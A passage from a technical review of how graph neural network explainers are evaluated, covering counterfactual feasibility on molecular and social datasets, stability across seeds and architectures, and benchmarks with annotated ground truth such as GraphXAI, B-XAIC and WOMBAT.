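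De Sanctis and colleagues report the size of an edit relative to the size of the graph. For CF² on Tree-Cycles, here a graph-classification task, this ratio is 0.491 with no variation. Deleting every edge of a tree with 28 nodes and 27 edges gives the same value, 27/(28 + 27) = 0.491. On IMDB-B, deleting every edge would give about 0.83, and CF²'s ratio is 0.80. CF² therefore very likely deleted all the edges. A model that assigns all graphs without edges to one class would then change its prediction for about half of a balanced dataset, which matches CF²'s 51%.

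The other methods' edits are large too. If the ratio counts nodes and edges together, as the Tree-Cycles figure implies, RSGG-CE made about 54 changes to an average IMDB-B network of 97 edges, and XPlore made about 78 changes to an average AIDS molecule of 16 bonds. XPlore still failed on two thirds of the molecules. De Sanctis and colleagues defend large edits by arguing that numerical summaries of the graph stay similar, but they acknowledge that XPlore doesn't enforce valence.

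### Whether feasibility has improved

Bechtoldt and Bender measured flip rate and chemical validity together. Their explainer, GDCE-I, uses a diffusion model, which learns to rebuild realistic molecules from random noise. GDCE-I records the random choices that would reproduce the original molecule, then reuses them to generate a molecule with the other class as the target. It can change atoms and bond types as well as add and delete bonds.

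All methods in the following table explained the same GCN on Mutagenicity. An edit counts in the third column if it changed the predictions of both the GCN and a second, separately trained classifier, and in the fourth if it also produced a valid molecule. The paper's definition of validity doesn't mention the second classifier, but its conclusion describes the fourth column's figures as requiring both conditions.

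| Method | Changed the prediction | Also changed the second classifier's | Also a valid molecule | Bonds added or deleted, relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 62% | 51% | 51% | 60% |
| C2Explainer | 69% | 56% | 0.2% | 139% |
| XPlore | 92% | 59% | 5% | 39% |
| D4Explainer | 14% | 13% | 12% | 40% |
| GDCE-I | 97% | 89% | 74% | 34% |

XPlore's results show that flip rate is a poor measure of feasibility. GDCE-I, by contrast, improves both flip rate and feasibility, even allowing for its inventors having run the comparison. However, it changes about 11 bonds and three atoms in an average molecule, far more than RCExplainer does.

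CF²'s 51% is compatible with the finding that none of its Mutagenicity counterfactuals stayed connected, because the two studies tested different things. Bechtoldt and Bender used RDKit, a chemistry program, to check valence and the compatibility of bonds. Deleting bonds can't give an atom too many bonds, so a molecule can lose more than half of its bonds and still pass, even in fragments. On the Benzene dataset, where the class depends on a ring of aromatic bonds, none of CF²'s edits passed, probably because RDKit rejects a partly deleted aromatic ring.

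The second classifier filters out edits that exploit a quirk of one trained model, which is sensible if the aim is to learn chemistry. But if the aim is to explain that model, the filter removes faithful edits, because the quirk is part of how the model makes predictions.

Bechtoldt and Bender also tested GDCE-I on 116 molecules with a nitro group on a benzene ring that the model had classified as mutagenic. GDCE-I changed the prediction for 115 of them, and 93% of the edits altered the nitro group or the ring. In one case it replaced the nitro group with a sulphur dioxide group, which is much closer to what a chemist might propose than a single cut.

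The 93% can't show that GDCE-I targeted the nitro group unless the edits to these molecules were much smaller than average. The ring and the nitro group together have nine atoms and nine bonds, so an edit that deletes five of a molecule's 31 bonds and changes three of its 30 atoms at random would alter at least one of them about 95% of the time.

Results for older methods also vary too much between papers for a reliable comparison. In *MPGE* (2026), which also introduces an explainer, a reimplementation of CF² flipped the predictions for 1.3% of the Mutagenicity molecules and CF-GNNExplainer flipped 2.2%, under a budget fixed in advance. Random edits flipped 22.5%. CF² flipped 50% in GNNX-BENCH and 62% in Bechtoldt and Bender's comparison, so the 1.3% probably reflects the settings or the budget.

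Some chemistry-specific methods avoid impossible molecules by construction, but their flip rates can be uninformative. *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (2025) reports that every method that proposed several candidates per molecule reached a flip rate of 100% after filtering, which is almost guaranteed when the filter keeps only candidates that change the class. The rate before filtering is more informative. It was highest for a baseline that directly searches for molecules of the other class, but this baseline also moved further from the original molecule.

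### Valid edits in a social network

Social graphs have no rule like valence, and Kosan and colleagues tested feasibility only on molecules. Bechtoldt and Bender also concentrate on molecules because valence makes unrealistic edits visible. Their TWITTER dataset doesn't cover social graphs, since its nodes are words in a tweet.

The way a social dataset was built imposes some rules on its graphs. Everyone in an IMDB-B graph has appeared in a film with the central actor, so deleting an edge to that actor leaves someone in the graph who would not have been included. An evaluator could check this rule as easily as connectedness.

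The edges also come in groups. A film with a cast of five creates ten edges, and removing one person would remove up to four of them at once. RCExplainer's one-edge edits would mean that two members of the same cast had not worked together, unless the edge came from a film with nobody else in the network. The dataset records who worked together but not in which film, so the graph alone doesn't show which edits are possible. A feasible edit would have to change a film's cast and then recompute the edges.

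REDDIT-B allows more edits, because almost any reply could have been left unwritten. However, removing a comment would also remove the replies to it, which may involve other users.

When node features encode each person's number of edges, an edit that deletes an edge must also update the features of the two people it connected. Otherwise the prediction may flip because the features no longer match the edges, rather than because the connection is missing.

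## Whether an explainer gives the same answer twice

Most of the scores so far come from one explanation per graph, but many explainers start from random numbers and can select different edges on the next run. If GNNExplainer highlights a nitro group in one run and a carbon ring in the next, for the same molecule and model, a chemist can't take either as the reason for the prediction. Researchers measure stability with the Jaccard index, and what a low index means depends on what they changed between the two runs.

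| Change | Should a faithful explainer select the same edges? |
|---|---|
| New random seed for the explainer | Yes, unless several explanations are equally good |
| Added edges or altered node features | Only if the model treats the altered graph the same way |
| Adversarial edge flips | Often not, because the attack aims to change the model's output |
| Another architecture | Not necessarily, because the new model may have different reasons |

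The stability measure in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* compares two explanations only if the model predicts the same class for both graphs and its outputs or internal vectors barely differ. The formula that Kosan and colleagues use has no such condition, so a low score may mean that the added edges changed how the model reached its prediction.

### Three seeds on the same model

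Kosan and colleagues ran five factual explainers on the same trained GCN, with three seeds each, and compared the top ten edges from each run. The table gives the range of overlap across the three pairs of seeds, beside the overlap expected between two random sets of ten edges.

| Dataset | Chance | GNNExplainer | CF² | PGExplainer | TAGExplainer | RCExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.81–0.87 | 0.95–0.97 |
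| MUTAG | 0.34 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.78–0.79 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.36–0.72 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.19 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.77 | 0.62–0.75 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.71–0.75 |
| NCI1 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.94 |
| PROTEINS | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.34–0.35 | 0.38–0.51 | 0.46–0.55 | 0.85–0.91 |
| IMDB-B | 0.05 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.32 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.56–0.67 | 0.70–0.75 |

They summarize GNNExplainer's index as "around 0.5". That is close to its average over the six datasets, but the values range from 0.18 to 0.80.

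The chance column comes from a short calculation. If two runs each pick $k$ of a graph's $m$ edges at random, each edge in the second set has a probability of $k/m$ of also being in the first. The sets therefore share $k^2/m$ edges on average, and together they contain $2k - k^2/m$ different edges. Dividing the first number by the second gives

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k}{2m-k}.$$

For ten edges and an average IMDB-B graph of 96.5 edges, this is 10/183, or about 0.05. The exact average is slightly higher because the index rises faster than the number of shared edges. It is about 0.06 for IMDB-B, 0.20 for Mutagenicity and 0.46 for AIDS.

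Raw overlap values from different datasets are not comparable because the overlap expected by chance differs. On IMDB-B, two GNNExplainer runs share about three of their ten edges, compared with one expected by chance. On Mutagenicity, they share about six, compared with three expected by chance. RCExplainer's runs share more than eight edges on IMDB-B.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) takes a similar approach outside graph learning. It compares the disagreement between repeated runs of SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, with randomised baselines.

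The formula uses average graph sizes, so it underestimates chance. If half of a dataset's molecules had 11 bonds and half had 21, chance would give 0.83 on the small ones and 0.31 on the large ones, an average of 0.57. The formula would give 0.45, the value for a molecule of average size.

The ranges also show that seeds affect the two types of explainer differently. GNNExplainer and CF² start afresh on every graph, so the effect of the seed averages out over hundreds of graphs and all three pairs of seeds give almost the same number. For an inductive explainer, one seed affects the explanations of the whole dataset, so three seeds are a small sample. On NCI1, RCExplainer's second and third seeds agreed at 0.94, but each agreed with the first at only 0.71.

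A shared scoring network probably helps inductive methods give consistent explanations, but those explanations can be consistently wrong. PGExplainer was far more stable than GNNExplainer on IMDB-B and Mutagenicity, despite its low sufficiency.

### Added edges, altered features and adversarial flips

Kosan and colleagues tested sensitivity to noise by adding edges between randomly chosen pairs of unconnected nodes. Inductive methods were again more stable than GNNExplainer and CF², and RCExplainer and PGExplainer were the most stable. Stability was lowest on IMDB-B, which they attribute to the larger number of edges to choose from. If explanations overlap less by chance on IMDB-B, stability would be lowest there even if the explainers handled noise equally well on every dataset.

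They attribute the weakness of transductive methods to an inability to generalise to unseen data, but much of it may simply come from restarting the explainer. GNNExplainer must fit a new mask to the altered graph, so its score can combine the effects of the noise and the restart, whereas an inductive explainer that is already trained does not need to restart. On IMDB-B, a restart alone lowers the index to 0.18, which leaves little for the noise to reduce.

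Explanations can also change without losing sufficiency. On PROTEINS and IMDB-B, the sufficiency of ten-edge explanations stayed level for some methods as the noise increased, but on Mutagenicity and AIDS it mostly fell.

The feature test altered the features of between 10% and 50% of the nodes. In PROTEINS, whose features are continuous, each value changed by at most a tenth of its standard deviation. In datasets with discrete features, each selected node received a random new feature, which in a molecule turns an atom into another element. Doing this to 15 of a molecule's 30 atoms produces a different compound, and a faithful explanation of the prediction for that compound may well differ too. GNNExplainer was the least stable method on both datasets tested, but only the changes to PROTEINS resemble small measurement noise.

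The adversarial test used an existing attack, adapted so that it can delete edges as well as add them. Stability fell further than under random additions, most of all for GNNExplainer. Part of the extra fall is unavoidable, because once the attack deletes an edge from the original explanation, no explainer can select it again. The attack was also weak, because it could query the model only once, which left little room to search for a damaging edge. The flips are even labelled random in the caption to the results. The test is therefore closer to a second noise test than to a test against a capable attacker.

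### Another architecture

Kosan and colleagues also compared the ten edges each explainer selected for the GCN with those it selected for a GAT, a GIN and a GraphSAGE model. They describe stability across architectures as the hardest goal, but an explainer can be faithful without it. If a GCN relies on carbon rings and a GIN on nitro groups, their explanations should differ.

The comparison is more useful beside the results for seeds:

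| Dataset | GNNExplainer, new seed | GNNExplainer, new architecture | RCExplainer, new seed | RCExplainer, new architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.81–0.85 |
| MUTAG | 0.57–0.58 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.47–0.76 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.46–0.47 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.46–0.56 |
| NCI1 | 0.44 | 0.37–0.39 | 0.71–0.94 | 0.49–0.53 |
| PROTEINS | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.37–0.42 |
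| IMDB-B | 0.18–0.19 | 0.17 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.26–0.33 |

RCExplainer's explanations change much more with the model than with the random seed, as they should if they depend on what each model learned. GNNExplainer's explanations change almost as much with the seed as with the model, so if it highlights different edges for a GCN and a GAT, the difference may come from the seed alone.

A more serious problem is that the graphs, rather than the explainers, seem to determine the overlaps on AIDS and PROTEINS. CF² and GNNExplainer have exactly the same overlaps across architectures, 0.80 on AIDS and 0.28 on PROTEINS, for all three alternative models. Two different methods would be unlikely to agree this closely otherwise. The most likely cause is graph size, since any molecule with ten bonds or fewer automatically scores 1. All 30 AIDS overlaps, across five explainers, are at least 0.80. GNNExplainer's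 0.80 on AIDS looks like its best result but may be no better than chance. Repeating the comparison with random edges would settle this.

Retraining a model with the same architecture can also change which features it relies on. *GRAFT* (2026) introduces a method for finding these node features across a whole dataset and compares the features selected after retraining with new seeds. The Jaccard index ranged from 0.11 for a GAT on CiteSeer, a citation network, to 1.00 for a GIN on Squirrel. A baseline that picks the most frequent features always scored 1.00 because it does not use the model.

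### Counterfactual edits

Counterfactual explainers generally score much higher on stability. Between seeds, the index was 0.84 to 1.00 for RCExplainer and 0.76 to 1.00 for CF², but only 0.19 to 0.55 for CLEAR. These figures compare the edited graphs, so two explanations that each remove a different edge from the same graph count as nearly identical. Kosan and colleagues acknowledge this effect.

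The bonds that neither run deletes raise the overlap index enough to change its interpretation. If two runs each delete a different bond from an average Mutagenicity molecule, the edited molecules still share about 29 of 31 bonds, for an index of 0.94. RCExplainer scored 0.96 to 0.98 on this dataset, which for a molecule of average size would mean that the two runs deleted the same bond only about 40% to 70% of the time. The comparison also leaves out every graph for which either run failed to find a counterfactual.

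Altering features affected the flip rate. On MUTAG, RCExplainer's flip rate fell from 60% to zero when 10% of the atoms changed, and it was zero again at 30%, 40% and 50%. CLEAR's stayed at 45% throughout, while CF²'s moved between 10% and 75%. Kosan and colleagues conclude that both CF² and CLEAR are markedly more stable than RCExplainer on this dataset, but that holds only for CLEAR. The test set had about 19 molecules, so none of these figures is precise. On Mutagenicity, RCExplainer's flip rate fell only from 60% to about 50%.

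### Restarting GNNExplainer

Di Mauro and colleagues found that optimising GNNExplainer for longer didn't make its rankings consistent. More steps might have helped because, with the original settings, the mask moves so little in 300 steps that part of its random starting order could survive to the end. The weakly correlated rankings in their main runs came from five restarts of 100 steps on each graph. In a separate pilot, they tried budgets of up to 1,600 steps and found no convergence at any of them, and the restarts still disagreed substantially about the top edges.

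Nerini and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but they compared whole vectors of edge scores rather than the top ten edges. GNNExplainer's scores had a stability of 0.96 to 0.99, close to the 1.00 of the gradient methods, which involve no randomness. If every edge had a weight near 0.5 that varied randomly by about 0.03 from run to run, their formula would give a stability of about 0.96, even though the order of the edges would be completely random.

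The pertinence results fit this explanation. Pertinence measures how often removing edges in the explainer's order damages the output more than removing them in random order, so a random ranking should score about 0.5. GNNExplainer's edge rankings scored between 0.48 and 0.60 on average across the four types of task. This shows that a nearly constant mask can look stable even when its edge ranking is little better than random. The result may not carry over to whole molecules, because these tasks concern single nodes and edges.

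### A study on random graphs

In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) tested GNNExplainer's feature mask instead of its edge mask. They trained GCN, GAT and GIN models to tell two kinds of random graph apart. Erdős–Rényi graphs place edges at random, so most nodes have a similar number of edges. Barabási–Albert graphs grow by adding nodes that tend to attach to well-connected ones, which creates a few hubs. Each node had four features: its degree, the average degree of its neighbours, its clustering coefficient (the proportion of pairs of its neighbours that are connected) and its core number (the highest $k$ for which it belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least $k$ edges).

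All the models reached 100% accuracy, but feature importance varied with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the node vectors and the random seed. Only the clustering coefficient had a consistently low score. The same instability appeared when the models classified randomised versions of four real networks, including the internet and US airports.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected GNNExplainer to rank degree highest, because the two kinds of graph, Barabási–Albert and Erdős–Rényi, differ mainly in their degrees. It often ranked neighbour degree or core number as high as degree or higher. This is weak evidence that the explanations are unfaithful, because the model may have used those features. If each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph adds three edges, nearly all nodes have a core number of 3, whereas core numbers in an Erdős–Rényi graph vary, so core number alone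 could be enough to classify the graphs.

The variation between seeds is more worrying, but changing the seed also meant retraining the model. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that either the model or GNNExplainer could have converged to a different solution. We can attribute the instability to the explainer only in tests that keep the model fixed, like those on GNNX-BENCH's GCN.

### A poor optimiser or several good explanations

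If GNNExplainer gives different explanations across runs on a fixed model, it may be failing to find the best explanation, or there may be several equally good ones and each run finds a different one. The user should distrust the output in the first case, while in the second each output is correct but incomplete.

Kosan and colleagues favour the second interpretation because sufficiency hardly varied between seeds even though the selected edges did. This argument is weaker than it looks because many different fragments can preserve a prediction, including some that the model didn't rely on, and the benchmark has no random baseline.

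Symmetric molecules are a cleaner test because they can have explanations that are exactly equally good. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, found that 93.4% of the Mutagenicity molecules have some symmetry, meaning at least two atoms can swap places without changing the model's input. In 25 MUTAG molecules, two nitro groups are interchangeable in this way. With a limit of ten edges, GNNExplainer included exactly one of the two groups in six of these molecules, although the model's output would have been the same for the other.

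Symmetry explains almost none of GNNExplainer's instability. When two seeds gave different explanations, one was a mirror image of the other in only 0.4% of cases. The instability could still come from equally good explanations that aren't symmetric, such as a nitro group and a ring that are each enough for the prediction.

In one molecule from the same experiments, GNNExplainer gave the two interchangeable groups total scores of 3.5 and 1.2, while gradient methods gave such pairs equal scores. A reader who took GNNExplainer's scores as measures of importance would wrongly conclude that one group mattered about three times as much as the other to this model. A short explanation may still reasonably include only one of the groups.

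Changing the objective can make GNNExplainer and PGExplainer more consistent. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds a term that keeps the GNN's internal vectors for the explanation close to those for the whole graph. Over five runs on Tree-Grid, the average distance between GNNExplainer's sets of six edges fell from 4.39 to 2.21, and PGExplainer's fell from 1.38 to 0.13. A later version, *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023), reports that on the molecules of Mutag, GNNExplainer's distance fell from 4.78 to 3.85 and PGExplainer's fell from 3.42 to 1.15.

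This shows that the original objective doesn't determine the explanation well, but it doesn't settle whether the extra term steers the optimiser away from bad solutions or just breaks ties between good ones.

High stability doesn't show that a graph has only one good explanation. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing between edges with equal scores. Always taking the edge that comes first in the file gave a stability index of 1.00, and choosing at random gave 0.80, although the explanations were almost always equally faithful. RCExplainer may therefore have high overlap on IMDB-B because it consistently picks the same one of many equally good explanations.

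The optimiser seems to cause much of GNNExplainer's instability. The rankings don't converge with more steps, and GNNExplainer gives unequal scores to groups that the model treats identically. Redundant edges probably add to the instability on dense graphs like IMDB-B. Comparing the final losses of several restarts would help to separate the two causes. If the losses differ, the user can discard the runs with higher loss. If the losses are equal but the edges differ, the user should report more than one explanation.

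### SubgraphX

The stability tables in GNNX-BENCH omit SubgraphX, and Nerini and colleagues excluded it because it didn't meet their selection criteria. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* tested eight explainers, including SubgraphX, on slightly altered graphs. On artificial node-classification datasets, PGExplainer was the most stable, with 35% less instability than the average of the others. SubgraphX gave the most faithful explanations on average but was less stable than PGExplainer.

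That test changes the graph rather than the seed. Verma and colleagues reran their own tree search method with several seeds on 20 graphs per dataset, but they recorded how much its scores varied rather than whether it selected the same edges.

SubgraphX's main source of randomness is the sample of 100 coalitions used to estimate each Shapley value. Two runs should follow the same path when one candidate is clearly better than the rest, but may diverge when the leading candidates differ by less than the sampling error. More samples should make SubgraphX more stable but even slower.

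## Tests on graphs with a known answer

A stable explanation can still be wrong, so researchers also test explainers on graphs whose correct explanation they already know, such as molecules whose label depends only on whether they contain a benzene ring. They score an explainer by how well its output matches the part of the graph annotated as determining the label. But the model may base its prediction on something else.

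### Where the mutagenicity answers come from

MUTAG contains 188 compounds and comes from a 1991 paper by Debnath and colleagues. The paper's title describes the compounds as aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds. Mutagenicity comes from a 2005 paper by Kazius, McGuire and Bursi, who searched 4,337 compounds for toxicophores, substructures associated with toxicity. They tested how strongly each candidate was associated with mutagenicity and approved 29, including certain nitro and amino groups.

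The labels come from the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to a compound and counts the colonies that grow because of a mutation. TU Berlin's *Data Set Characteristics Version 1* describes a later collection that includes the 2005 data. In that collection, a compound is positive if growth rises significantly in at least one bacterial strain, with or without a liver extract that can turn harmless compounds into mutagens. Compounds can therefore get the same label for different chemical reasons.

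When Ying and colleagues introduced GNNExplainer, they presented carbon rings with nitro or amino groups as the expected explanation. Later papers used these groups as the correct answer when testing explainers. *DT+GNN* (2022) cites four earlier explanation papers that treat nitro groups as the correct explanation.

This key makes little sense for the original MUTAG. If every compound contains a nitro group, its presence can't distinguish the mutagens from the rest, and an accurate model must use something else, such as the rings. A faithful explanation might then omit the nitro group and get a low score.

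GraphXAI, the benchmark introduced in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, uses a subset of the 2005 data. It keeps the 1,768 compounds whose labels match the presence or absence of five toxicophores: amino, nitro, nitroso and azo-type groups, and aliphatic halides. The annotations therefore fit the labels because the benchmark excludes compounds where the two disagree. It probably applied another filter as well, since otherwise the five toxicophores would predict the correct label for only 41% of the 4,337 compounds, which is worse than guessing.

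GraphXAI also calls this subset MUTAG. The B-XAIC paper describes MUTAG as having about 1,800 graphs but cites the 1991 paper, and the NICE paper labels its Mutagenicity results "Mutag". A published MUTAG score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of graphs.

### The objection to answer keys

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) object that a model can predict a label well without using the annotated part of the graph. A faithful explainer then scores low for highlighting what the model used, while an unfaithful one can score high for highlighting the annotated part. *BAGEL* raises the same concern.

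Faber and colleagues still recommend artificial graphs with known answers, but they found that existing ones had several flaws. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises these flaws, which imply four conditions for a fair test:

- Each class has its own evidence in the graph.
- The annotated part contains no more evidence than the model needs.
- Simple rules that ignore the model, such as choosing the nearest nodes, score badly.
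- The model is accurate and its architecture suits the task.

BA-2Motifs fails the first condition. Each of its graphs contains either a "house", which is a square with a triangle on top, or a five-node cycle. *DT+GNN* uses decision trees inside a GNN so that people can read its rules. On this task, it learned to recognise only houses and classified everything else as a cycle by default. An explainer that highlighted the cycle would therefore get a perfect score for an unfaithful explanation.

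The house also contains more evidence than a model needs. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber and colleagues (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. They propose searching for the most compact part that makes the model confident and treating that as the correct explanation. This tailors the answer to the model, but it favours explainers like GNNExplainer that search for the same thing.

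PageRank did best on GraphFramEx's artificial graphs even though it ignores the model, which shows why the third condition matters. The fourth condition matters because even high accuracy doesn't show which rule a model learned.

To avoid these flaws, Faber and colleagues built three artificial tests, named infection, community and saturation in their code. By default, the code repeats each experiment ten times with a four-layer GNN.

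Other papers have responded by changing what they test. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) generates a typical graph for each class and judges it by the model's score for that class. This removes the need for an annotation, but a graph can score close to 1 and still look nothing like the training data. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* trains a deliberately biased model on an artificial dataset called MixMotif and checks whether explainers expose the bias. PGExplainer often missed the bias, and the paper's own method did better. This test is closer to how people would use an explainer, although the exact answer is again unknown.

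### GraphXAI's annotated datasets

GraphXAI's standard artificial graph has 13,150 nodes and starts from 1,200 house-shaped motifs. The benchmark's generator grows a small subgraph around each house, then joins the subgraphs so that every node has one or two houses in its immediate neighbourhood. The task is to predict whether a node has one or two. Each node also has 11 features, four of which correlate with its class.

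GraphXAI's developers say that the generator avoids the flaws identified by Faber and colleagues, but its definitions suggest that it may not. Because the GNN has three layers, the annotation marks every house node within three steps of the classified node, whereas the label depends only on houses in the immediate neighbourhood. The "correct" explanation can therefore include houses that are irrelevant to the label. A GNN could also predict the class at least partly from the four informative features, without finding any houses.

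Each of the eight explainers selects the top 25% of nodes or edges, and the score is the Jaccard index between this selection and the annotation. If there are several valid answers, the score uses the best match. With a GIN on the standard artificial graph, SubgraphX scored 0.32 for nodes, GNNExplainer 0.10 and random nodes 0.15. With a GCN, SubgraphX scored 0.38, GNNExplainer 0.10 and random nodes 0.08.

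GraphXAI has three molecular datasets besides its version of MUTAG:

- Benzene has 12,000 molecules, and the task is to detect a benzene ring.
- Fluoride-Carbonyl has 8,671 molecules, and a positive one contains both a fluoride and a carbonyl group, which is a carbon with a double bond to oxygen.
- Alkane-Carbonyl requires an unbranched alkane chain and a carbonyl group. The paper gives its size as 1,125 molecules in one place and 4,326 in another, and its results table omits this dataset.

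The next table shows how closely each explainer's output matches the annotation, along with its unfaithfulness. Unfaithfulness is $1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, where zero is best and KL measures how much the model's output changes when only the explanation keeps its original values.

| Dataset | Measure | Random | GNNExplainer | SubgraphX | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG subset | Match | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.049 |
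| MUTAG subset | Unfaithfulness | 0.590 | 0.618 | 0.611 | 0.443 |
| Benzene | Match | 0.108 | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.044 |
| Benzene | Unfaithfulness | 0.513 | 0.444 | 0.513 | 0.182 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | Match | 0.087 | 0.094 | 0.008 | 0.091 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | Unfaithfulness | 0.440 | 0.423 | 0.466 | 0.174 |

The two measures differ most on Benzene. SubgraphX matched the ring best, but its explanations were no more faithful than random ones. Integrated Gradients was the most faithful but matched the ring less well than random atoms did. Either the model doesn't rely on the whole ring, as Faber and colleagues would suspect, or hiding atoms is a poor test of what the model relies on.

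Standard message-passing networks cannot, in general, detect particular ring structures, because each node receives only summaries of its surroundings. A GNN can still classify the Benzene molecules well if some local feature of their carbon atoms nearly always indicates a benzene ring. The model may therefore be relying on that feature instead of the whole ring, and it might need only a few of the ring's six atoms.

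SubgraphX matches the answer poorly on Fluoride-Carbonyl partly because it returns one connected subgraph, while the two groups can be at opposite ends of the molecule. But this doesn't fully explain a score so far below random, since a subgraph around either group would match part of the answer.

On the MUTAG subset, no method did much better than chance, and the highest match score was 0.085. The averages cover every molecule in the test set. If some of these molecules have no annotated group, any explanation of them scores zero, which would lower every explainer's average.

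### B-XAIC and molecules with nothing to highlight

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, test explainers separately on molecules with and without an annotated part. They sampled 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like compounds, and used fixed structural rules to label them for seven tasks. Three tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus or any halogen. Two others are to detect indole (a pair of fused rings) and any of the substructures known as PAINS, which often cause false positives in drug screening. The last two are to detect molecules with more than four rings and molecules with a ring of more than six atoms.

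A rule sets each label, so the annotation marks exactly the atoms that determine it, unlike in the mutagenicity data. If a molecule contains the pattern, the explanation's score is the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen atom in the pattern ranks above a randomly chosen atom outside it. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average. If a molecule lacks the pattern, no atom should stand out, because no particular atom is the reason for an answer such as "no boron". The explanation passes in this case if no atom's score is an outlier, meaning more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) below the lower quartile or above the upper one.

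Proszewska and colleagues tested nine explainers, none of which searches for subgraphs. The table gives some of the results for a GIN, averaged over the tasks. The last row is a calculated baseline that gives every atom or bond the same score.

| Explainer | Atoms: no outliers | Atoms: AUROC | Bonds: no outliers | Bonds: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| PGExplainer | – | – | 0.05 | 0.37 |
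| Saliency | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Same score everywhere | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

GNNExplainer was barely better than chance at finding the pattern, but it had the highest combined average for bonds, 0.54, because it did best on the outlier test. This average is misleading, because a baseline that gives every atom the same score averages 0.75, more than any of the nine explainers achieved for atoms or bonds. Even random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would nearly always pass the outlier test, because its limits would typically be about −0.5 and 1.5. The AUROC is more informative, and on that measure the gradient methods were clearly better at finding the right atoms.

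The models are also weaker than the paper suggests. It states that the GIN's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, exceeds 98% on every task, but its table gives 92.9% for PAINS and 93.0% for large rings. Only 5.5% of the molecules have a large ring. If the F1 score is averaged over the two classes, weighted by class size, a model that always predicted "no large ring" would score about 92%. The GIN may therefore have learned very little about ring size, in which case there was no large-ring rule for an explainer to find. Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee their models use the intended chemistry.

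Luo, Yin and colleagues used four of these tasks in the NICE paper, also with a GIN. GNNExplainer's AUROC for bonds was between 0.58 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 for random scores and an average of 0.52 for GNNExplainer in the original benchmark. The two papers used separately trained models and possibly different GNNExplainer settings, so the size of GNNExplainer's advantage over chance remains uncertain.

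They also used the annotations to test masking itself. On the ring-counting task, the normalised fall in the prediction was 0.57 when they masked everything except the annotated bonds, and 0.59 when they kept random bonds at the same sparsity instead. A test based on this masking would hardly distinguish the annotated answer from a random one. The gap was larger on the ring-size task, with 0.36 for the annotated bonds and 0.48 for random ones. These results could mean that masking disrupts the model too much, or that the model doesn't use the annotated rings.

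### WOMBAT and models built by hand

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 GNNs by hand so that each detects one chemical pattern. This removes the doubt about what a model learned in training. Two of the researchers also worked on B-XAIC.

Each layer works like a set of logic gates. One gate in the model for Pattern 4 detects a nitrogen with single bonds to at least four carbons. The layer adds up a message of 1 from each such carbon and subtracts 3. A ReLU then turns any negative result into zero, so the gate is active only if there are at least four carbons. Later layers combine these gates, and the readout checks whether any atom has all the required signals.

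Matuszek and colleagues checked the models on millions of molecules from PubChem, a public chemical database, including many that lack the pattern but resemble it, and found no mistakes. They also prove that, with one of the two readouts they tried, the annotated atoms have the best possible Fidelity+ and Fidelity-. If the pattern occurs only once, no smaller set of atoms can preserve the prediction. For these models, the results of a deletion test therefore match the known answer. Setting an atom's features to zero also removes it cleanly, because the atom can then neither send nor receive messages.

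They tested seven explainers. The next table gives each explainer's mean AUROC on the 14 models with this readout, and its AUROC on a fifteenth model that uses a more conventional GIN-type layer to detect a fluorine atom together with a carbonyl group.

| Explainer | 14 pattern models | Fluorine-and-carbonyl model |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| PGExplainer | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| SubgraphX | 0.89 | 0.66 |
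| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Saliency | 0.50 | 0.79 |

GNNExplainer averaged 0.54, with a perfect score on one model and exactly 0.50 on the other 13, where it gave no useful ranking. Matuszek and colleagues also tried tuning it, with 50,000 random combinations of settings on a single molecule, but none produced a correct explanation.

The likely cause is the soft mask. If a mask halves every message in the nitrogen example, four carbons send a total of 2 instead of 4. After subtracting 3, the gate outputs zero, and small changes to the mask don't change that. The optimiser therefore gets no gradient from the gate, and the size penalty applies equally to the relevant and irrelevant parts. Trained GNNs usually respond more gradually, so GNNExplainer probably does better on them, as it did on the fluorine-and-carbonyl model.

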